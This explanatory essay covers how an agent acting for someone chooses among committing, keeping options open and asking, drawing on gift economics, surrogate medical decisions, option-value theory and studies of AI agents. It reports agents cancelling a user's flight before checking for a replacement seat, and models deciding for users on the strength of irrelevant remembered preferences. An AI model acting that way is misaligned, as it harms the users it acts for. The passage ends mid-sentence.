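# When an agent acting for someone should decide, keep their options open, or ask

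## What can an agent do when it does not know what someone wants?

People often choose for one another. A parent buys a coat for a grown daughter, or a secretary books a hotel for a manager. AI systems now also book travel and sort email for their users. Economists and lawyers call the one who acts the *agent* and the person they act for the *principal*. The agent should serve the principal's preferences but usually knows them only in part. Research on what the agent should do in that case comes from decision theory, the economics of gifts and flexible contracts, and computer science research on machines that have to infer the goals of the people they help.

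AI companies have adopted legal terms such as "principal." Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude lists three types of principal: Anthropic itself, businesses that build products on Claude, and users. Their wishes can conflict, but even the simpler case of one principal with one set of preferences is hard.

### Basic concepts

*Preference uncertainty* is the agent's uncertainty about what the principal wants, expressed as probabilities over possible preferences. For example, a host who has forgotten whether a guest eats meat might think there is a four in five chance that they do. Often the agent is uncertain because the request leaves out details. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Book a flight to London", which doesn't specify a budget, a departure time or a preference about layovers. Past bookings may hint at these, but even a more capable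 agent could not work them out from the request alone.

Some uncertainty that seems to be about what a person wants can be resolved by looking up more information. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva". The search finds two matching reservations but displays only one. The agent can open the second before asking the user anything, and the paper recommends looking when a read-only lookup can settle the matter and asking when none can. On 16 tasks of this type, 23 of 36 earlier AI agents acted on the displayed record in more than half of their runs. The newest Claude and GPT models in the study always opened the second record, and then never acted without asking.

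The *expected value* of an action is the average value of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a concert ticket costs $50 and would be worth $80 to a friend if they like the band and nothing if they don't. If the giver thinks the two are equally likely, the ticket's expected value to the friend is $40, $10 less than it cost.

An action is *irreversible* when nobody can undo it, or when undoing it isn't worth the trouble. You can move a badly placed sofa, but a bad haircut is irreversible for some months. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) distinguishes exact restoration from compensation. Exact restoration requires a full record of how things stood and the ability to put them back without anyone else's help. It also requires that no outsider has seen or acted on the change, because deleting a public message does not make its readers forget it. Compensation,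 such as a refund, may leave a good deal of harm behind. The paper treats reversibility as separate from how bad a mistake would be and how sure the agent is.

Whether a step does lasting damage can depend on when the agent takes it. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to cancel an outbound flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Some leading models cancelled first, found that there was no suitable seat, and then reported the failure to a user who now had no flight. If they had checked for seats first, they would have found the problem while the user still had a reservation.

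The *value of information* is the expected gain from learning something before choosing, compared with choosing now. A shopper who texts a flatmate to ask which milk to buy gains a little, because the wrong carton costs a couple of dollars. Asking which sofa to buy would gain them much more. If the shop has only one kind of milk, the answer is worth nothing, however unsure the shopper is, because it can't change what they buy.

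### Three moves

An agent that does not know what its principal wants can commit, preserve options, or defer. *Committing* means making a specific choice that is hard or impossible to undo. *Preserving options* means taking an action that leaves the specific choice for later, which often means giving something up. *Deferring* means letting the principal decide.

All three can come up in a single chore. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, a user asks an assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. An assistant that starts deleting at once commits, which OpenAI marks as a violation. In the approved response, the assistant proposes to preserve options by archiving the promotional emails, so the user can still recover them, and to defer by showing the user the list of newsletters before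 unsubscribing from any. OpenAI's general rule for agents with unclear goals is to err on the side of caution, "minimizing expected irreversible costs". That wording comes from the October 2025 version; OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 2026 revision whose main announced changes concern other subjects.

An agent can defer by asking a question and acting on the answer, or by handing the decision back to the principal. A waiter, for example, can ask "red or white?" and then pick the bottle, or bring the wine list and let the customer choose. Asking a question takes less of the principal's time, but it helps only if the agent can turn the answer into a good choice. Handing the decision back requires less understanding from the agent, and it is also the natural course when the agent lacks the authority to choose.

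*Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents a similar set of options: ask the user, search, act reversibly, or commit irreversibly. It scores each option by the probability that the task succeeds, minus a penalty for the burden of the interaction and another for the risk of an unauthorized irreversible act. Searching is the one addition to the three moves, and it belongs before them because a quick lookup may remove the uncertainty that made them necessary.

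An agent can also ask too many questions. Anthropic wants Claude to seek clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but lists needless check-ins on simple tasks among the behaviours that make the model annoying. OpenAI tells its models to avoid trivial questions. Neither company gives a number for how much ambiguity justifies a question, and finding one requires a calculation.

### A ticket for Thursday or Friday

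An assistant has to book a trip for a principal who needs to travel on either Thursday or Friday. The assistant gives Thursday a probability p. The trip is worth $300 to the principal on the right day and nothing on the wrong one. The assistant must book now because no seats will remain later. A fixed ticket costs $200 and allows no changes. A changeable ticket costs $240 and holds a seat on either day. Answering a question takes attention that the principal values at c dollars.

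To commit, the assistant buys the fixed ticket for Thursday. The ticket costs $200 and brings $300 if Thursday is the right day, which has probability p, so its expected value is 300p − 200. (If Friday is likelier, the assistant buys for Friday and 1 − p replaces p.) The changeable ticket is worth 300 − 240 = 60 if the right day becomes clear before departure. Asking is worth 300 − 200 − c = 100 − c if the principal answers correctly and in time, since the assistant can then buy the right fixed ticket.

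| Move | Expected value | At p = 0.7 | At p = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commit (fixed Thursday ticket) | 300p − 200 | $10 | $70 |
| Preserve options (changeable ticket) | 60 | $60 | $60 |
| Defer (ask, then buy a fixed ticket) | 100 − c | $100 − c | $100 − c |

At p = 0.7, the assistant should ask if the question costs less than $40 and otherwise buy the changeable ticket. At p = 0.9, it should ask if the question costs less than $30 and otherwise buy the fixed ticket. The two tickets are equally good when 300p − 200 = 60, which is at a p of about 0.87.

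Other plans do worse. Staying at home is worth zero, and buying a fixed ticket for each day costs $400 for a trip worth $300. A refundable Thursday ticket would not replace the changeable one, because a refund does not provide a seat on Friday.

For a principal whose time is worth $60 an hour, $30 is the value of half an hour. Answering a text message takes a few seconds, so in most real versions of this case the assistant should ask. The cost c becomes large when the principal is asleep or in surgery, or has already answered twenty such questions that day. The same formula applies to handing the booking back, but c is larger because the principal then has to compare the fares and buy the ticket.

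The value of the answer depends on what the assistant would do without it. At p = 0.7, the assistant would fall back on the changeable ticket, worth $60, so the answer adds $40 before subtracting its cost. If only fixed tickets were on sale, the fallback would be worth $10, and the same answer would add $90.

### Why confidence does not settle it

The best move depends on the circumstances as well as the assistant's confidence, so a rule of asking until confidence passes some threshold, perhaps 90 percent, and then acting will sometimes pick the wrong move. In the table below, confidence is exactly 0.9 in every row, but deciding, keeping options open, and asking are each best in at least one row. A question costs $50 unless the row gives another figure.

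| Circumstances, all at p = 0.9 | Fixed ticket | Changeable ticket | Ask | Best move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original prices | $70 | $60 | $50 | Commit |
| A question costs $10 | $70 | $60 | $90 | Defer |
| A question would cost $10, but the assistant cannot reach the principal | $70 | $60 | none | Commit |
| The changeable ticket costs $220 | $70 | $80 | $50 | Preserve options |
| The changeable ticket costs $220, but the assistant learns nothing more before it must fix the day | $70 | $50 | $50 | Commit |
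| The trip is worth $600 on the right day | $340 | $360 | $350 | Preserve options |

Besides confidence, the agent has to know the stakes, how much flexibility and a question cost, whether it can reach the principal, and whether it will learn more before it has to choose. Confidence can also change a great deal without changing the decision. At the original prices, with a question costing $50, the changeable ticket is best at both p = 0.5 and p = 0.85.

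Stakes are the easiest of these to test. Dong and colleagues had language models play a guessing game with two kinds of rounds. A correct guess earned 1 point for naming an animal and 10 for diagnosing a patient. One version of the agent asked questions until its stated confidence reached a threshold. Another asked only when it expected a question to gain more points than asking would deduct. When each question deducted 0.01 points, the second version scored 14.14, while the first scored 11.49 with its best-tuned threshold. A single threshold requires the same confidence for an animal as for a diagnosis, despite the difference in stakes. The models date from 2025, but a better model using a single threshold would have the same flaw.

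People seem to take stakes into account, though only mildly in the one experiment that bears directly on this. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people how likely they would be to act on an unclear instruction or ask about it. A mistake meant opening the wrong kitchen cabinet in some scenarios and breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer in others. More serious mistakes raised the rating for asking by about 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 8.5. Going from one possible reading of the instruction to two raised it by about 20 points, and a third reading added nothing. These are ratings of imagined situations, and people might be more careful in real ones.

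A threshold also leaves out what the agent may learn by acting. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, point out that users often correct an assistant without being asked. If an assistant misreads a question and the user can correct it in a sentence, asking first may save no effort, but a correction can't undo the purchase of the fixed ticket.

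Some uncertainty makes no difference to the choice. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a group choosing an apartment with one preference still unsettled. If the same apartment is best either way, the agent can choose it without asking. Current models get this wrong surprisingly often. On 4,320 tasks, half of which called for acting immediately, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 321 wrong or unreadable decisions, 303 of them on tasks where an acceptable action was already available. The changeable ticket also suits both possible preferences, but the principal pays $40 extra for it.

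Finally, every figure for the fixed ticket is correct only if the assistant's p is accurate. Suppose an assistant puts the chance of Thursday at 0.9 in many cases, but Thursday is right in only 70% of them. If asking a question costs $50, the assistant will buy the fixed ticket and gain $10 on average, when the changeable ticket would have gained it $60. The $50 difference is its *regret*, the expected value it loses by not making the best available move.

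## How well does one party choose for another?

An assistant can badly misjudge what someone wants. Economists have measured how badly people misjudge what others want by studying Christmas presents, where the giver chooses a specific item for someone else, who can say afterwards what it was worth to them.

### A gift is a purchase made for someone else

*The Deadweight Loss of Christmas* (Waldfogel, 1993) compares gifts with cash. Suppose an aunt has $50 to spend on her nephew. If she gives him the money, he buys whatever he likes best. If she buys him a $50 scarf, he might be just as happy with $35 in cash. The remaining $15, which she spent without benefiting him, is the *deadweight loss*. The scarf's *yield* is its value to him divided by its price, or 70 percent.

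If the nephew knows his own tastes and what the shops sell, his aunt can at best buy what he would have bought, which is no better than giving him cash. To do better, she has to know about something he doesn't.

A giver usually can't be sure how much the recipient will value a gift. Waldfogel therefore treats that value, g, as random, with a probability density f(g). The amount the giver has decided to spend is g₀, and U is the recipient's utility function, which converts dollar values into satisfaction. The giver should give cash when

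U(g₀) > ∫ f(g) U(g) dg

The left side is the utility of the cash, and the right side is the expected utility of a gift that costs the same.

Suppose a giver finds an old lamp at a flea market for $64. It would be worth $121 to the recipient if it suits their flat and $16 if it doesn't, and the giver thinks these are equally likely. The lamp's expected value is $68.50, which is $4.50 more than its price. But the recipient may be *risk-averse*, meaning they prefer a sure amount to a gamble with the same average. A common way to represent this is U(g) = √g, where each extra dollar adds less satisfaction than the one before.

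- Cash: √64 = 8
- Lamp: ½ × √121 + ½ × √16 = 5.5 + 2 = 7.5

Cash is the better gift, although the lamp is worth more on average. The recipient would be equally happy with the lamp or $56.25 in cash. The giver should buy the lamp only if the chance that it suits the flat is above 57 percent. For a recipient who doesn't mind risk, 46 percent would be enough.

Giving cash instead of buying the lamp keeps the recipient's options open. The changeable airline ticket cost $40 more than the fixed one, but giving $64 in cash costs no more than buying the lamp, so the giver needs a good reason to commit to the lamp.

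The rule predicts that people who choose gifts badly will give cash more often. If givers think recipients are risk-averse, those whose gifts vary widely in how well they suit the recipient should also give cash more often.

### What students thought of their presents

Waldfogel tested these predictions on economics undergraduates at Yale. In January 1993, 86 students estimated what friends and family had paid for all their holiday gifts, and said how much they would have paid for the gifts themselves, ignoring sentimental value. The estimated cost averaged about $438 per student, and the students would have paid an average of $313. The yield, which is the amount a student would have paid divided by the estimated cost, averaged 66.1 percent across students.

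In March, 58 students valued 278 gifts one by one. This time Waldfogel asked how much cash would leave them indifferent between the gift and the money. The average yield per student was 87.1 percent, including gifts of cash, which lose no value. The 246 non-cash gifts yielded 83.9 percent.

People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the January question gives low values and the March question gives high ones. Waldfogel concluded that the true loss lies between a tenth and a third of what givers spend. Americans spent about $38 billion on holiday gifts in 1992, which puts the loss at $4 billion to $13 billion.

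The 83.9 percent average gives a $10 gift the same weight as a $1,000 one. Weighted by dollars spent, the March loss was smaller. The non-cash gifts cost $84.00 on average and were worth $77.60, or 92 percent of their price.

The averages differed greatly by giver:

| Giver | Non-cash gifts | Average yield | Share of all gifts given as cash or gift certificates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friend | 31 | 98.8% | 6.1% |
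| Significant other | 8 | 91.7% | 0% |
| Parent | 113 | 86.5% | 9.6% |
| Sibling | 49 | 86.2% | 5.8% |
| Aunt or uncle | 24 | 64.4% | 14.3% |
| Grandparent | 15 | 62.9% | 42.3% |

Grandparents chose worst and gave cash most often, with aunts and uncles second in both. The rule predicts this pattern, which suggests that many people know when they are bad at choosing for someone.

Friends look like nearly perfect choosers because two of their 31 gifts had yields above 300 percent. Without those two, the friends' average would be below 85 percent, about the same as for parents and siblings. The evidence for the gap between immediate and extended family is stronger. Yields also fell as the age difference between giver and recipient grew, up to about 30 years.

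These yields cover only the givers who bought something. If the grandparents who gave cash would have chosen very good presents, the table would understate how well grandparents can choose. Waldfogel thought this implausible, since it would mean that the best choosers were the ones giving cash.

The rule is less good at predicting how many people give cash. With these yields, nearly every grandparent, aunt and uncle should have given cash, but more than half of grandparents' gifts and 86 percent of aunts' and uncles' gifts were not cash. Waldfogel suggested that givers enjoy choosing and that cash carries a stigma. The American Economic Association's *Did holiday gift giving just create a multi-billion-dollar loss for the economy?* (2015) raises the possibility that givers also overrate their ability to pick good gifts. Overconfident givers would commit too often, like the assistant that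 put the chance of Thursday at 0.9 when it was 0.7.

### A dispute over size and sign

Other economists soon reported that gifts create value. Principe and Eisenhauer (2009) review the dispute in *Gift-giving and deadweight loss*, and their own survey found a loss of about 7 percent.

Solnick and Hemenway asked graduate students and staff at Harvard, along with members of the public, about three gifts each. After they removed five outliers, the average yield, meaning the recipient's valuation of a gift divided by its estimated cost, was 214 percent. The median was 111 percent, according to the American Economic Association, so a minority of very high valuations must have pulled up the average.

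Waldfogel replied in 1996 that people who have to pick three gifts tend to pick their favourites. He also suspected that some respondents had included sentimental value despite the instructions. His follow-up found an average yield of 0.929.

The wording of the question also mattered. Solnick and Hemenway had asked how much money would make the recipient "equally happy", because they thought "indifferent" was too technical for the public. Ruffle and Tykocinski tried both wordings and got significantly higher values with "equally happy". They inferred that this phrase led people to think more fondly of their gifts.

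List and Shogren used real money instead of a hypothetical question. In their study, 36 undergraduates at the University of Central Florida brought their gifts to a laboratory, where the researchers offered to buy them in an auction. Each student named the lowest price they would take, and a randomly drawn offer set the price for everyone who had asked for less. A student gained nothing by exaggerating, because their figure decided whether they sold but not how much they received. The auction gave yields of 1.21 to 1.35. Some of that may be the endowment effect, people's reluctance to part with things they own.

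In 2005 Waldfogel began comparing gifts with things people buy for themselves. Previously, a gift counted as a gain if its yield, or value per dollar spent, was above 1. But people often buy things that are worth more to them than the price. If someone pays $50 for a coat that is worth $65 to them, the yield is 1.3. A $50 gift worth $55 to them has a yield of 1.1, which is a gain by the old standard but about 15 percent less than the coat's yield. Waldfogel estimated that gifts produce 10 to 18 percent less value per dollar than people's own purchases. This comparison also reduces the problem of wording, since a question that inflates the value of gifts should inflate the value of other possessions too.

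In a poll of 45 economists, 17 percent agreed that specific gifts are inefficient compared with cash, and a slim majority disagreed. The evidence doesn't settle whether the average gift is worth its price. For an agent, comparing gifts with people's own purchases is more useful, because the usual alternative to choosing for someone is letting them choose. Gifts do worse than people's own purchases, but by less than Waldfogel's original upper estimate of a third.

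### When a gift beats cash

Some gifts are better than cash because the giver knows more than the recipient. A friend who reads widely may find a novel that the recipient has never heard of and will love. Waldfogel's model allows for this, and even for a giver who knows of tastes the recipient hasn't discovered yet.

Kaplan and Ruffle pointed out that a giver can also save the recipient the trouble of looking. Suppose a traveller buys a $20 jar of spice abroad for a friend who values it at $35. Finding it at home would take time the friend values at $25, so if given $20 in cash, the friend would buy something ordinary instead. The jar is worth $15 more to the friend than the cash, even though the friend already knew they wanted it.

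Other explanations concern what the gift conveys. In Prendergast and Stole's account, a well-chosen present shows that the giver understands the recipient. Cash can't show this because anyone can give it. In Camerer's account, a gift is useful because it is inefficient. People who exchange gifts expect to keep exchanging them, so offering or accepting an inefficient gift shows an interest in a long relationship. An efficient gift wouldn't show this, because it would also attract someone who had no such interest.

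These theories explain why people don't always give cash for birthdays, but they do little to justify a secretary or a piece of software choosing a hotel for a manager, who doesn't want the booking as a sign of affection. Such an agent has to justify a commitment by having better information or by saving the manager time. It may be able to do both, for example by comparing two hundred hotels while the manager is in a meeting.

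Waldfogel notes that even when the giver enjoys giving a gift, there is still a loss if the giver would have equally enjoyed giving something else of the same cost that the recipient would have valued more.

### Relatives deciding for patients

Medicine provides another test of how well people know each other's wishes, with more at stake. When a patient is too ill to decide, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would want. Researchers can test such *surrogates* while the patient can still answer. They describe a situation, such as permanent coma, ask the patient whether they would want a given treatment, and ask the surrogate to predict the patient's answer.

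In a 2006 review, *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random yes-or-no guesses. They did no better when the patient had picked them for the role, or when the two had already discussed treatment.

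Part of the reason conversation didn't help may be that people project their own wishes onto others. In 2001, Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found that surrogates' predictions were closer to what the surrogates wanted for themselves than to what the patients wanted.

If relatives are only moderately accurate, a statistical rule might do about as well. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler argued this in 2007 for a rule that predicts a patient's choice from what most people want in the same circumstances. In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues proposed training a language model on a patient's own writing and past decisions. Such a model would have some of the personal information a relative has, without the relative's tendency to project their own treatment wishes onto the patient, but its training might still bias its predictions.

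A surrogate has fewer options than someone buying a gift, because there is no medical equivalent of giving cash and the patient can't say what they want. Starting a treatment sometimes preserves options, since doctors can withdraw it later, but a patient who would have refused it has to undergo it in the meantime.

### Telling an AI agent or showing it

An AI agent can learn about the person it acts for from what they say or from what they have chosen before. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two approaches in a study of 267 American adults. Each person first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a sure payment and a chance of a larger one, then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the 13 choices, and another received the instructions. Each copy then predicted the person's choices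 in 13 new but similar pairs. Participants had reason to take care because the agents' choices could determine their bonus.

| What the agent had | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |

The agent predicted more accurately from choices than from written instructions, but by only three percentage points. More usefully, two choices were enough to match the instructions, provided they came from the harder questions. Two choices on easy questions, where most people agree, raised accuracy only to 68 percent.

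The last row shows that written language can convey the information, but people didn't include enough of it. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546. People wrote "highest" and "chance" about five times as often as Claude did, while Claude was more likely to write "expected" and "value".

Some preferences are especially hard to put into words. Many people would take a sure $30 over an 80 percent chance of $40, but would prefer a 20 percent chance of $40 to a 25 percent chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so expected-utility theory predicts the same preference in both. Ellis and Huang counted how often each participant violated the theory in this way or a related one. Each violation lowered the accuracy of the agent with written instructions by 4.1 points, but that of the agent with past choices by only 2.6. The two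 methods worked about equally well for people who never violated the theory.

Participants were poor judges of which method suited them. Choices worked better for 46 percent of them and instructions for 28 percent, with a tie for the rest. When they had to pick one agent to act for them, 56 percent of those without a tie picked the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. An agent therefore can't assume that a principal who insists on giving written instructions has picked the better method.

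About a quarter of the predictions were wrong even with all 13 choices. A stronger model might not do much better, because a standard economic model of risk preferences, fitted to the same choices, was right 75 percent of the time. Thirteen choices may not contain enough information to improve on that, and people also change their minds between questions. The study covers only small gambles, and a person may find it much easier to write down that they hate early flights than to write down how they feel about risk.

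### What models do when nobody has stated a preference

An agent with no information about its principal still has to pick something, and models bring leanings of their own. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investment portfolios without telling them how much risk the investor would accept. They described each portfolio by its expected return μ and its standard deviation σ, which measures how much the return varies. They then fitted each model's choices to the formula

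V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where V is the portfolio's value to the model and β measures its dislike of risk. All 12 models had a positive β, so all were risk-averse, but the most cautious had a β nearly four times that of the least cautious.

To see how much this matters, take a safe portfolio with a 6 percent return and a standard deviation of 10, and a risky one with an 11 percent return and a standard deviation of 30. The estimates for four of the models imply these values:

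| Model | β | Value of safe portfolio | Value of risky portfolio | Favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 5.6 | 7.8 | Risky |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 5.5 | 6.9 | Risky |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 5.0 | 3.9 | Safe |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 4.4 | −0.6 | Safe |

An investor who gave no instruction about risk would tend to get a different portfolio from GPT-4o than from GPT-4o mini, although OpenAI makes both.

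The models always favoured a portfolio that was better on both return and risk, and they rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. But when both options were the same portfolio, most models strongly favoured one label over the other. Adding a clearly inferior third option also changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two. These effects change the decision mainly when the options are close, which is also when the principal's own preference would matter most.

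Buchanan and Foster had models answer in a single token, roughly one word, without reasoning first. Newer models that reason before answering may behave differently. Buchanan and Foster also retrained one small model to match two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices on new portfolios came very close to both targets. A developer can therefore change a model's default attitude to risk, but someone still has to find out the principal's attitude.

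When an agent shops for someone, the page itself can influence its choice. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues built a mock online store and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. AI agents generally preferred cheaper products with better ratings, as most shoppers would. They were less likely to choose a product marked as sponsored and much more likely to choose one the store endorsed.

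Position on the page had a large effect, and it differed between models. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first had about the same effect as halving its price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move offset a price increase of only about 17 percent. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, while telling them to prioritise price made them much more sensitive to price. Newer models do better when one product is clearly best, but position still affects their choices.

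People also favour the top of a page. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared five models with data on human shoppers over 7,000 sessions and found that the AI agents inspected more listings. A low rank made the agents less likely to look at a product, but the effect was smaller than for people. However, how thoroughly agents search seems to depend on cost and instructions. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly*, reports another simulation by Wadi and Ma in which agents found the lowest unit price less often when the instruction was vague and looking up product details carried a charge.

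Sellers can exploit the same gap. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two matched products and added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. Among the sentences that led models to choose the product almost every time at equal prices, the price increase required ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. Some of this influence could be reasonable, since a claim that 10,000 customers bought a product may be real evidence of quality. But the user never said how much such a claim was worth to them. Most of the models in the study are also now old.

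A model can also infer too much from a little information about the user. Researchers at the Wharton business school had models choose among eight sports watches. One cost $29.99 and had a perfect rating, while the others cost at least $359 and had lower ratings. 林 (2026) reports in *AI幫買東西，一句偏好改了選擇* that when the researchers added one remembered fact, such as that the user loves hiking, Claude Opus 4.8 switched to an expensive Garmin watch in about three quarters of its runs, and most of the other models moved the same way. Some hikers would gladly pay the extra $329 or more, but a love of hiking doesn't show whether this user would.

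A remembered preference can lead a model to decide for the user even when the preference isn't about the choice. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) covers 20 decisions that depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. With nothing relevant in memory, the models almost always set out the trade-off. When memory held a note that the user likes short answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite simply named an option in 38 percent of its answers, and a DeepSeek model did so in 33 percent.

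## When is it worth paying to keep a choice open?

Giving someone cash keeps their options open at no extra cost, but most flexibility costs money or causes delay. A refundable hotel room costs more than a prepaid one, and a tailor who waits for the customer to choose a lining will finish the suit later. Much of the theory of what flexibility is worth comes from economists who studied wild land, where keeping a choice open means giving up the money that development would have earned in the meantime.

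### A choice that can only go one way

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published the basic argument in 1974. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) presents it in a two-period model. In the first period, a planner decides whether to develop a tract of wild land without knowing what it will be worth later. Development can't be undone, but if the planner preserves the land, they can decide again in the second period, by which time they will know its value.

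Suppose that development would be worth $60 million in the second period. Preservation would be worth $100 million if researchers find a useful plant there and nothing if they don't, and the two are equally likely. If the planner will learn nothing more, development is the better choice, because preservation is worth only $50 million on average. But a planner who will find out about the plant can wait, then preserve the land if the plant is found and develop it otherwise. That yields $100 million half the time and $60 million the other half, or $80 million on average. Learning adds $20 million, but only if the planner hasn't already developed the land.

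In general, let B(0, θ) be the second-period benefit of preserved land and B(1, θ) that of developed land, where θ stands for whatever the planner will learn. With E for expected value, the gain from learning is

E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

This can't be negative, because a planner who learns θ can always ignore it. In the example, the planner should develop immediately only if that earns at least $20 million more in the first period than preservation does. A planner who looked only at averages would develop for any first-period gain.

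Fisher and Hanemann applied the model to a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Breeders hoped to use it to produce corn that regrows every year. Using partly hypothetical figures, they calculated an expected future benefit of $3.1 billion from developing the land and $0.76 billion from preserving it. Preservation had only a one in four chance of bringing any benefit, but the option to decide later was worth $328 million.

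This argument holds even if the planner doesn't dislike risk, but it assumes they will learn the same things whether or not they develop the land. For an agent, that assumption is often false. Someone who isn't sure whether they like opera won't find out by putting off their first visit. When people learn mainly by trying things, a small commitment can be better than waiting.

### Two quantities called option value

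Economists use "option value" for two different quantities, which *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) distinguishes. The *quasi-option value*, from Arrow, Fisher, Henry and Hanemann, is the value of learning for someone who has preserved their options. It equals the value of preserving them with learning minus the value of preserving them without it. The *Dixit-Pindyck option value*, from Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book on investment, is the net value of being able to postpone the decision, given that one will learn by waiting. It equals the best result available to someone who can act now or later minus the best available to someone who must act now or never.

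In the ticket example, the probability of Thursday is 0.7 and the trip is worth $300 on the right day. The changeable ticket costs $240 and the fixed one costs $200.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changeable ticket, if the assistant learns the day in time | 300 − 240 | $60 |
| Changeable ticket, if it learns nothing | 0.7 × 300 − 240 | −$30 |
| Fixed Thursday ticket | 0.7 × 300 − 200 | $10 |
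| Quasi-option value | 60 − (−30) | $90 |
| Dixit-Pindyck option value | 60 − 10 | $50 |

An assistant that learns nothing will still send the principal on Thursday, but will have paid $40 more than necessary for the ticket. The two option values differ by exactly that $40, and they would be equal if flexibility were free. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that they were always equivalent, which Mensink and Requate corrected in 2005. They call the gain from postponing without learning the "pure postponement value", which here is −30 − 10 = −$40. They add it to the quasi-option value to get the Dixit-Pindyck value.

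The assistant should pay at most $90 for flexibility. After paying the $40 premium, the principal gains $50. If the assistant mistook the $50 for its limit, it would refuse a changeable ticket at $260, even though that ticket would still be $30 better than the fixed one. If it mistook the $90 for the net gain, it would value the changeable ticket at $100 instead of $60 and choose it over asking a question that costs $20, even though asking would be worth $80.

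The quasi-option value can also be positive when the agent should commit. At p = 0.9, learning the right day would add $30 to the value of the changeable ticket, but the fixed ticket is still the better purchase. Once the assistant has bought the fixed ticket, that information is worth nothing, which is why Fisher and Hanemann call option value a *conditional* value of information.

### The break-even premium

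Learning the right day helps only if the assistant's first guess was wrong. This has a probability of 1 − p, and the changeable ticket then saves a trip worth $300. The largest premium worth paying is therefore

300 × (1 − p)

Setting this equal to $40 gives the same break-even p as before, about 0.87, and the changeable ticket is worth its premium only below that. (If p is below about 0.13, the assistant should buy a fixed ticket for Friday.)

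| Probability of Thursday | Largest premium worth paying | Gain over the fixed ticket after paying $40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | $90 | $50 |
| 0.8 | $60 | $20 |
| 0.9 | $30 | −$10 |
| 0.95 | $15 | −$25 |

When neither day has a probability above two thirds, a fixed ticket is worse than staying at home. The assistant should then buy the changeable ticket at any price below $300.

These figures assume that the assistant is certain to learn the day in time. If the chance of that is q, the changeable ticket's advantage at p = 0.7 is 90q − 40 dollars, so the ticket is worth buying only if q is above 44 percent. Before paying for flexibility, an agent should know where the information will come from. It has a good reason to buy the changeable ticket if a conference organiser has promised to confirm the date on Monday, but only a weak one if it has a vague feeling that things may become clearer.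 Some people also never use the options they have paid for.

As Fisher points out, postponing a decision gains nothing if the agent will learn nothing in the meantime, so the option then has no value. Option value also shrinks if the agent can undo the action. Suppose the airline would exchange the fixed ticket for a $50 fee. Guessing the wrong day would then cost $50 instead of $300. At p = 0.7, wrong guesses would add an average of $15 per trip, which is less than the premium for the changeable ticket. The changeable ticket would be better only if the exchange fee were above $133.

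Delay can also lose more value than the information adds. In one of Traeger's examples, an investment costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Investing now is worth 1 on average. An investor who waits will know the return and invest only if it is good, gaining 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. But waiting multiplies that gain by a discount factor β, so it is worth 1.5β and is better only if β is above two thirds. If β is 0.6, waiting is worth 0.9, so the investor should invest now. The quasi-option value is still 0.3, while the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero because the investor is free not to wait.

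AI agents seem to take few irreversible steps now. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's public API. Claude classified the actions, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to undo. An agent that books travel or pays bills probably has to consider option value more often.

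### Menus and unknown tastes

The assistant with the tickets knows that the right day is either Thursday or Friday, but agents often can't list so clearly what they may learn. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, showed how to describe a wish for flexibility without such a list.

Kreps considered a person who picks a *menu* now and one item from it later. He assumed that a menu is at least as good as any part of it, along with some technical conditions. He proved that the person then behaves as if they were unsure of their own future tastes and valued each menu by the formula

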